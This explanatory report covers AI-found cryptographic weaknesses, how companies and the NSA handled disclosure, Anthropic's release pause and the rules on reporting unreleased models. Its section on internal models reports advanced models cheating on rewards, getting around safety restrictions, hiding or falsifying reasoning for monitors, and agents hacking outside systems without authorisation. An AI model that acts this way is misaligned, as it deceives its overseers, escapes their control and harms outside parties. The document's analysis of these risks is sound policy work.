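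Suppose the primes are 3 and 11. Then N is 33 and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 20. If e is 3, d is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21, which is one more than 20. To encrypt the number 4, a sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The owner of the private key calculates 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets back a remainder of 4. Anybody can factor 33, but real keys usually have an N of at least 2,048 bits, or more than 600 digits, and no publicly known method can factor a well-chosen N of that size on ordinary computers.

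Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common kind, relies on a different problem that is also easy to set and hard to solve. The two kinds protect web traffic, online banking and card payments, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026).

A mathematical weakness is a way of solving the underlying problem with less work than experts thought necessary, so a program can follow the standard perfectly and still be exposed. Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses had "always existed", meaning the attacks would have worked from the start if anyone had known how to carry them out.

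A weakness can be serious without breaking a scheme. According to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), factoring a 2,048-bit RSA key takes about 10¹¹ times more work than ordinary computers can manage. A method that cut the work by a factor of a million would be a major mathematical advance, but the task would still take 100,000 times more work than those computers can manage. Outsiders do not know how large an improvement the companies found.

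Anthropic had published a smaller example in July. Mythos Preview worked largely on its own for about 60 hours and found a hidden symmetry in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Digital signatures prove who wrote a message or program. In the smallest test version, the finding cut the work of recovering a private key by a factor of 67 million, from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, according to Birch (2026) in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme from the US standards process.

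### Moving to post-quantum cryptography

Unlike a software bug, a mathematical weakness can't be fixed by correcting faulty code. Longer keys sometimes restore the lost security, but they make a scheme slower and bulkier. Anthropic calculated that HAWK would need keys twice as long, which removed much of the reason for using it. If a weakness is severe enough, users have to move to a scheme that relies on a different mathematical problem.

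The move to new encryption had already begun. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* recounts how the computer scientist Peter Shor discovered in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. Nobody has built one large enough to break real keys this way, but cryptographers have designed replacement algorithms in case somebody does. NIST, the US standards agency, published the first post-quantum standards in 2024. These also help against the new findings because they rely on different mathematics.

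To migrate, an organisation first has to find every place where it uses the old algorithms, including in products it bought. It can then replace the encryption of data in transit, but only on connections where the other end also supports the new method. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* describes how the company did this in its Chrome browser and its internal systems. Replacing signatures is more complicated, because a device that accepts only updates signed with an old kind of key may need new hardware, or one last update signed with the old key, before it can trust a new kind.

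Protecting encrypted traffic is urgent because an attacker can record it today and decrypt it years later. Migrating to new encryption protects only messages sent afterwards. A June executive order, as summarised by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), warned that foreign actors might already be collecting data this way.

Before December, the US government had planned a slow migration to post-quantum cryptography. Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives deadlines of 2027 for new purchases for national security systems and 2035 for all such systems. The June order and a memo to federal agencies, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), were already meant to speed up the government's own migration.

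The new standards may also have weaknesses. Several of them rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic published an AI-discovered method that a quantum computer could use to attack some lattice problems. It is unrelated to the weaknesses the companies kept secret. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which 21 cryptographers formed in November, concluded that attacking even the smallest versions of the standards with this method would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which is much worse than existing methods. But CIRG thought that others would probably improve the attack. It advised organisations to keep migrating, use the highest security level they could, combine schemes that rely on different mathematics, and build systems that let them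 replace any scheme quickly.

### From private reports to a joint statement

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been talking to the government since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics relevant to encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

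| Date (2026) | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Summer | The companies begin private talks with the government |
| November, or possibly earlier | The NSA reportedly asks for a pause in cryptography research |
| 28–30 November | Rumours spread that an AI company has broken 2,048-bit RSA |
| 2 December | The NSA and a group of three agencies publish separate notices; eight technology companies call for faster migration |
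| 3 December | Newspapers report that the companies' unpublished findings prompted the warning, and that the NSA had asked for a pause |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm the findings in a joint statement |
| 8 December | The NSA responds publicly to reports of the request |

Word of the findings began to leak in distorted form. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had predicted that AI companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells". *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributed much of the early talk to a misreading of this remark. An Anthropic engineer then shared a link to a forthcoming CIRG statement, which turned out to be about lattices. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency was "intensively reviewing" claims that somebody had broken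 2,048-bit RSA. According to VandeHei, the NSA published its warning sooner than even the companies had expected.

### What the companies kept back

The joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), gives enough information to justify a migration but not enough to reproduce the discoveries.

| What the companies disclosed | What they kept back |
| --- | --- |
| They found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models | Which models, and the methods they used |
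| The weaknesses are mathematical and affect cryptography in use today | Which algorithms and key sizes |
| They are not an immediate threat to the public | How much computing an attack would need |
| They found them "in recent months" | The exact dates |
| NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected | What they tried against those standards |

The companies also restricted internal access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and began adding safeguards to stop commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks.

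Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, wrote that organisations should assume that "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" could be at risk. That is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't establish that the companies found weaknesses in both. The NSA also briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but not an immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

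The evidence is better than one company's word, because two companies reported similar discoveries and a British agency vouched for them. But outsiders still cannot check how serious the weaknesses are. The companies could have published a cryptographic hash of each finding for readers to check later, as Anthropic did for the software flaws that Mythos Preview found, but the joint statement contains no hashes.

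The companies moved the deadline for migrating their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. This is the one commitment they made that outsiders may be able to check. A hurried migration is expensive and disruptive, so the new date is a better sign than their wording of how seriously they take the problem.

### Two notices on one day

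The two government notices of 2 December gave different impressions of the danger. In a notice it issued alone, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the other, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director found no immediate and widespread threat. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices.

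Both notices could be accurate. The NSA was advising the owners of national security systems, whose information may have to stay secret for decades and whose enemies include governments with enormous computing budgets. An attack that costs hundreds of millions of dollars would be a significant threat to them but not an immediate one to someone shopping online. The agencies could have explained this without revealing the algorithm. Without that explanation, a company reading both notices could not tell whether to begin an emergency migration or follow its existing plan.

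Bitcoin fell by more than a quarter that week, from about $59,600 at Tuesday's close to about $43,200 on Saturday afternoon. Its owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, so an attacker who could work out their private keys could spend their money. The price rose from about $43,300 to $44,700 within three minutes of the joint statement, but soon fell back. The statement reassured the public in general but did not mention elliptic curves, so bitcoin's owners still did not know whether their signatures were secure.

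### The reported request for a pause

*The New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, says the newspaper relied on people familiar with the matter and the request came before the rumours of late November. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, and said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work and build on it.

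The joint statement did not mention a request or announce a pause. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). This does not rule out a narrower request, since a company could suspend one line of research without slowing AI in general. Both newspaper accounts describe a request, whereas the export control order of June was binding.

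VandeHei reported more broadly that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The article compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" but named none of the models.

### Google DeepMind and 1024-bit RSA

Google DeepMind had been much more open in November, when it published two papers on attacking 1,024-bit RSA keys. Antipov (2026) describes both in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*.

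The paper on signatures describes a way to carry out an existing attack with less computing. An attacker sends about four billion chosen inputs to a service that signs them, then uses the signatures to forge a new one without learning the private key. Another group had demonstrated this in September, using computing equivalent to one processor core running for 1,380 years. Two DeepMind agents repeated the attack with 391 core-years, mainly by improving the code and organising the calculation better. They wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 distributed experiments and fixed their own errors. Their calculation took 3.2 days on up to 300,000 cores, compared with five months for the September experiment.

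Factoring the same key directly would take 500,000 to a million core-years, over a thousand times as much computation as the forgery. But the attack works only if the service signs data that the attacker controls almost directly. This form of the attack fails if the service itself hashes the message before signing, as many do. DeepMind tested its version on a software simulator with a known answer, whereas the September group had attacked a real signing device.

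The other paper proposed a cheaper way to factor many keys. The shared preparation would cost about as much as breaking one key does now, and each key would then cost about one-thirtieth as much to break. The *Scenario-Based Evaluation* estimates that breaking one 1,024-bit key costs about $30 million. If both estimates are right, breaking 100 keys would cost roughly $130 million instead of $3 billion. The saving is theoretical because nobody has yet implemented the method.

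DeepMind could publish all this because 1,024-bit RSA was already obsolete. NIST has long told organisations not to create signatures with such keys, although they may still use them to verify old signatures. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reported that AI-assisted teams had factored keys of 862 and 896 bits in September, using Claude for the second. Anyone still using 1,024-bit keys had therefore had plenty of warning, and publication gave them another reason to switch to longer keys, which most software already supported.

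Weaknesses in an old standard can also affect newer ones. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) notes that the September attack also lowered the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses. But *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that keys of 2,048 bits and above remained secure. If DeepMind's methods had made attacks on those keys practical, publishing would have been much harder to defend.

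### Publishing or withholding a finding

AI companies made four different decisions about cryptographic findings between July and December.

| Finding | Did people rely on the system? | Was an attack practical? | What the developer published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HAWK, July | No, it was a candidate standard | Only against a small test version | The method |
| 1,024-bit RSA, November | Only on outdated systems | Forgery was, under special conditions | The methods |
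| Lattice standards, November | Yes | No, by an enormous margin | The results, two weeks after showing them to outside cryptographers |
| Unnamed algorithms, December | Yes | Not immediately | Only that the weaknesses existed |

The companies withheld the details only when people relied on the system and an attack might become practical before they could replace it. This is a reasonable rule. If Anthropic had published the December methods, every bank, hospital and government using the affected algorithms would have had to replace them before someone with enough computing power attacked. Migration takes years, far longer than the usual deadline for fixing a software flaw, and a published method cannot be withdrawn if it turns out to be more dangerous than its discoverers thought.

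The methods are unlikely to stay secret until everyone has migrated. Two companies found weaknesses independently within a few months, so others with similar models may soon find them too, and they now know there is something to find. "American labs are not the only research labs," the companies wrote. Secrecy may give organisations more time to migrate, but those that wait for the last deadline in 2035 cannot count on the methods still being secret.

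Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepted the case for careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people trust cryptographic systems because they have survived decades of open attempts to break them. It also argues that mathematical discoveries cannot be kept within one country or a few companies, so a pause would not stop an adversary from making them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in people trusting cryptography, but many cryptographers without that interest agree with her about open testing.

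The cryptographer Matthew Green, who also wrote about the July findings in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), thought AI had become good at attacking cryptography at an ideal time. Willison (2026) quotes his reasoning that researchers are still considering many new schemes, so finding the bad ones now would give everyone more confidence in the rest. HAWK fits this argument because its designers withdrew it before anybody depended on it.

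These arguments are strongest for research on the replacements for RSA and elliptic curves. Organisations are about to entrust their data to lattice-based standards for decades and need to know about any weakness as early as possible. More research on the old systems is less useful to defenders who have already decided to abandon them, and spies could steal any improved attack. A pause only on improving attacks on the old systems would therefore do much less harm than a pause on all cryptographic research. The published accounts do not specify which kind of pause the NSA wanted.

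The joint statement cites Goldwasser's argument against slowing research, but that argument also depends on open inquiry and independent review. The Rupture Brief pointed out that the companies were applying the argument to findings that outsiders could not examine. It also warned that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails was becoming confined to two AI companies and the officials they consult.

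A few others, including Cloudflare and the British agency, know something, but the American companies and officials decided whom to tell. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. It could use a secret weakness to read other countries' messages, so it has a motive to delay disclosure. Its public call for immediate migration is evidence that it isn't acting on that motive, since the weakness becomes less useful as more people migrate. Allies that the NSA has not briefed still have to take its word that it is not using the weakness against them.

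Secrecy also makes it harder to decide what to fix first. Suppose a hospital uses RSA to sign software updates for its scanners and elliptic curves to encrypt patients' records in transit, and has the staff to replace only one system this year. If the companies found a weakness in RSA alone, the scanners might deserve priority, but the hospital cannot know whether they did. Naming the affected algorithm would help the hospital choose, but it would also tell attackers which algorithm to concentrate on.

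Confidential review by independent cryptographers would address some of these problems without releasing an attack. Anthropic showed its lattice results to several members of CIRG on 16 November, two weeks before publishing them, and CIRG offers advice on how to disclose a break. CIRG has also asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Reviewers from several countries could check whether the December weaknesses are as limited as the companies say and whether the new standards avoid them. But each additional reviewer makes a leak more likely, and a review would not settle when to publish. The joint statement sets no date or condition for releasing the methods.

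## Anthropic's release pause and the case against keeping models internal

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models. Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers, which block or reroute dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. In April it had withheld a single model, Mythos Preview, but the new pause applies to every new frontier model and has no fixed end. Anthropic could therefore build up several strong models that only its staff and chosen partners use. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were already debating whether the public should get such models at all.

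### What Anthropic stopped

Amodei (2026) mentions the pause in one sentence of a 4,000-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the pause had delayed some launches and would last until Anthropic could improve its classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need.

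This wording does not affect models already on sale, such as Claude Fable 5.2. It also lets Anthropic use new models internally and give them to vetted organisations, as it did with Mythos Preview. Anthropic does not seem to have published a test that the filters must pass, so the company alone will judge when releases can resume.

Amodei also described three restrictions on training and internal use.

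| Measure | What Anthropic holds back | What can continue | When it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models, access for vetted users, internal use | When Anthropic judges its misuse classifiers good enough |
| Limit on internal use | Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Limited use and testing | After more testing and stronger monitoring |
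| Pretraining delay | The first stage of training for the next model, planned for November | Other research | January at the earliest |
| 14-day wait | Use of each new, more capable model in research to improve later models' capabilities | Other internal uses | 14 days after the model's training |

Some news reports confused the release pause with the pretraining delay. Johnson wrote that Anthropic was delaying a model's release by six weeks, and the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described the training delay as a release pause. The two measures are independent, though readers could easily have concluded from these reports that releases would resume in January. If Anthropic finished training a strong model in November, the release pause would keep it from the public until the filters improved, which might take a month or a year. Staff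 could use it for capabilities research after two weeks, and pretraining of the next model could start in January even if the filters were not ready.

The measures also address different dangers. Misuse classifiers mainly guard against misuse by customers. Amodei said the pretraining delay would give Anthropic time to protect the next model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), no particular incident led to the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if progress on safety is unsatisfactory. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others.

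### Three options for the strongest models

On 24 November Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debate inside the companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some insiders thought researchers would find a solution, but others were not convinced.

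The sources gave two main reasons for their fears. First, more capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, including by getting around safety restrictions. Second, developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch it planning something wrong, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the monitors.

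One proposal was for companies to stop releasing new frontier models to the public and use them only internally. This would prevent customers from misusing the models and let the companies keep using them for research.

Another option was to keep the models internal but sell narrow products built on them, for fields such as business, science and mathematics. Such products, like the Mythos 5 code scans that Anthropic already offers, would be harder to misuse than the models themselves. But the company would have to design a product for each use, so many harmless uses would go unserved. A deceptive model could also still give customers bad work.

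Some people inside and outside the companies wanted them to stop training new models entirely. Unlike the other proposals, this would prevent new dangers from arising during training. But it would do nothing about the powerful models the companies already had, and if only one company stopped, its competitors could continue.

Mills's sources were anonymous and the article gives no test results, so it is hard to judge how common these fears were. But the companies' actions fit the account. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour and adopted safety requirements that it said could slow releases, and Anthropic announced its own pause six days after the article appeared.

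### The dangers of a model nobody outside can use

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of its models as well as what it released.

Unreleased models have already caused harm outside the companies that built them. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. After disclosing three incidents of its own that month, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its pre-release models and briefly stopped its own tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. A ban on general release would not have prevented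 such incidents, because the models caused them during the companies' own work.

Using these models for AI research adds another risk. A model that has learned to cheat on tests may help write its successor's training code, select its data or grade its answers. It could pass on its faults or make them harder to detect, and the successor might then help build the next model. Anthropic's staff already rely heavily on Claude for this work. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

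Amodei presented the 14-day wait as a first small step towards a speed limit on this process, known as recursive self-improvement. The wait gives staff two weeks to find a model's faults before it can help make later models more capable. In February Anthropic allowed only a day for its alignment review before staff began using Mythos Preview, and the review missed the model's most worrying behaviour. Anthropic discovered that behaviour over several weeks of use, so 14 days may be too short. Staff will also need to use a new model enough during the wait for rare faults to appear.

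### How far the public falls behind

Even before the pause, the companies' own staff could use stronger models than the public could. The public got a model of the same class as Mythos Preview 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff did. If METR's estimate is right, models now improve about as much on those tasks in 15 weeks as they did in 30 weeks a year earlier. The gap in capability can therefore grow even if the company takes no longer to release each model.

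Most researchers, journalists and officials learn about AI from the models they can use. A legislator who sees a public chatbot make simple mistakes may conclude that strict rules can wait, even though an AI company's staff are already using a model that does not make those mistakes.

In November outsiders learned that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped to produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. The companies had in effect disclosed that their internal models could do mathematics that the best human mathematicians had not managed.

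A mathematical proof is unusually good evidence of what an unreleased model can do, because mathematicians can check every step without access to the model. But a proof does not show how much computing and human guidance the model needed, whether the model deceives its users, or whether it can break into a bank's computers. A company can also announce a proof of a famous theorem and not disclose a less flattering ability, so its published successes are a poor guide to the risks of its internal models.

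Outside evaluators can learn more by working inside the company. Anthropic has given what it calls "employee-like access" to METR, to SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and to the consulting firm Accenture. METR based its finding about the pace of progress on internal data and staff interviews, which people testing a public model could not have used. Evaluators could also examine models during the release pause. Anthropic gave this access voluntarily, but Amodei wants the law to require it at all frontier companies.

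### Who gains from an internal model

Keeping a model internal gives its developer an advantage that nobody else can buy. When a company sells a model to everyone, universities and drug companies of any size can use it on similar terms. If only the developer's staff can use the model, the developer chooses which problems to use it on and benefits first from the answers. Selling narrow products would share some of the benefits, but the developer would still choose the fields and the customers. The developer could also use the model to build better ones, increasing its lead over everyone without access.

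The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a public statement on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and calls on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signatories include AI safety researchers and people who want AI developed as fast as possible, as well as the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

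The statement appeared before Anthropic announced its release pause, and it does not settle what the company should do with a dangerous model. Signatories who support open-source AI would probably want more people to have the model, while those who fear losing control of AI would want nobody to build it. They agree only that a single company should not make that decision on the grounds that it trusts itself more than its rivals.

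In announcing the statement, the Center for AI Safety made three accusations, which Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out. It said that Anthropic:

- warned about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage
- dropped its unilateral commitments to pause when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February
- lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

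The charge about the policy is largely correct. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that the company had replaced its promise to stop training models that crossed certain danger thresholds with promises of safeguards and published evaluations. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe. GovAI noted that Anthropic can use its new Risk Reports to warn that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high, even if it continues development itself.

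In June Anthropic still maintained that a pause by one company would mostly give its competitors the lead. By November it had held back releases and delayed a training run without waiting for competitors to agree, though its policy required neither step. Critics can fairly reply that Anthropic can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, whereas breaking a written commitment would at least have been embarrassing.

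Others objected to Amodei's role in deciding how fast AI should develop. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Dave Karpf responded to the first of Amodei's two essays on the subject, which was published in September. Karpf agreed that commercial competition made the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. He questioned whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would put profit before safety.

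### How much time the measures gain

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much Anthropic's measures would slow the arrival of dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median of only two to three days for the six-week pretraining delay, and suggests that the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is so small because Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better training methods and improving existing models during the delay, then apply what they learned when pretraining starts in January.

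The 14-day wait attracted less attention but could matter more, because Anthropic would repeat it for each new model that advances the frontier. Lifland estimated that repeating it throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies. Lifland estimated that this would delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are medians from a forecasting model with very uncertain assumptions.

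Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that if six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, six waits of 14 days would gain 84 days. He thought the offer hopelessly inadequate even on the assumption, which he considered optimistic, that no progress would happen during the waits. He also criticised Amodei for putting off the longer wait until competitors had to adopt it too.

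None of these estimates covers the release pause. The pause does not directly slow research, and might speed it up if Anthropic used for research the computing power it would have needed to serve a new model to customers. Its benefit is that fewer people can misuse a strong model while Anthropic works on the filters.

Lifland's estimate also leaves out part of the benefit of the pretraining delay. Six weeks to protect the weights could prevent a theft, even if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days. The value of that time depends on what the reassigned staff achieve, which outsiders cannot yet measure. Lifland called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but thought making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China.

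### The share price and Amodei's reply

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened on 30 November and closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45. The previous week they had fallen below their initial price of $83, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic's initial valuation was $1.5 trillion, so the rise added well over $200 billion to its value. A cynic might call Amodei's announcement good advertising, as critics had said of the Mythos Preview launch.

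The share price is weak evidence for this, because investors may have liked the prospect of fewer accidents and lawsuits, or of rules that would also slow Anthropic's competitors. Nobody can separate the essay's effect from the effect of the weekend's rumours about encryption, either. The rise does make it harder to call the measures a sacrifice by shareholders, but Anthropic still loses the revenue from any model it holds back, and its lead may shrink. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

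Amodei tells critics that a careful company at the frontier can make the whole industry safer, a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top". Job candidates who choose Anthropic for a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in it. He acknowledges that leading the field also speeds it up, and that Anthropic has made many mistakes. He argues that the company's record still supports the strategy, because it has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead.

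In October he had cited the decision to hold Mythos back for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). That figure seems to count from the start of internal use, since the public waited only two months after the announcement. Ordinary pre-launch testing would have taken up part of the four months anyway, so not all of it was a sacrifice.

Amodei rejected a complete halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that companies could not build it safely.

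Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepted that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage. But he thought its safety standards were far too low for superintelligence, and argued that by racing to lead the field Anthropic pushes others to race as well. Amodei's own essay partly supports this criticism, because he concedes that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in front. Nate Soares (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, argued that anyone who takes on building superintelligence has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

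Amodei does want to change some of them by law. In June he had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, and he now proposed that this power cover internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases. Lifland expected bitter disputes over how to judge the risk, but supported the proposal because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the dangers of their own work.

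## What developers must report about models they have not released

A government can judge an unreleased model only if someone tells it about the model. The EU AI Act has required some reporting since August 2025 and California's SB 53 since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws requires a developer to tell anyone as soon as it finds a dangerous capability. Most of the duties they impose begin when outsiders get access to the model, when a regular report is due, or after a serious incident.

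### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It places its heaviest duties on large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The law counts a model as deployed once the developer makes it available to any third party for use, even a single customer. Third parties whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model are an exception, so a developer can give a model to outside testers without publishing a report.

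In the report, a large developer summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

Anthropic's policy was unclear about whether sharing Mythos Preview with partners counted as deployment. Under SB 53, it did count unless the partners were mainly evaluating the model. Anthropic could argue that the partners were mainly evaluating it in the weeks before the system card was published, and the law does not define evaluation.

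A developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model that only its staff use. Instead, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments removed that requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

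The summaries may also omit the kind of ability that worried Anthropic in April. A risk is catastrophic under SB 53 if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident also has to involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
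- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

If a criminal has a model write an exploit and then directs the attack personally, the attack does not clearly fit any of these. Helping a person make a biological weapon counts, but helping a person hack a power grid may not.

Developers must report critical safety incidents whether or not they have released the model. But most kinds of incident count only after serious harm, and even the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The deception has to happen outside a test designed to provoke it, so the test results that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra would probably not have qualified.

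Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe it. A large developer also risks a penalty for breaking its own safety framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a breach.

When a company keeps a model internal, its staff may be the only people who can contradict what the company says about it. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they warn the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. Amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from this protection.

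### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. It copies most of SB 53, including the definitions of deployment and catastrophic risk, so it has the same gap for attacks that people direct. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the two laws' requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

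New York's *A. 9449*, the Assembly's version of the amended text, is stricter than California's SB 53 in several respects. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must agree to any change from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries. The office can also pass those summaries to other government bodies, whereas SB 53 provides for forwarding only incident reports and whistleblowers' reports.

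A large developer will need to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, even if it never releases the model. The statement covers the company's owners and contacts, not what its models can do. The office may consider further reporting requirements, so it might be able to require reports on dangerous capabilities without a new law.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

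The EU's rules depend mainly on whether a company places a model on the European market. It does so when it first supplies the model there for distribution or use in the course of business, even free of charge. Giving access to one European bank could be enough. The AI Act does not cover research and testing before that point. Its recitals also exclude a company's own model used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

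The strictest duties cover general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. A company that plans to sell a model in Europe may therefore have to notify the Commission before training ends. It is doubtful whether the duty applies to a model the company never intends to supply there.

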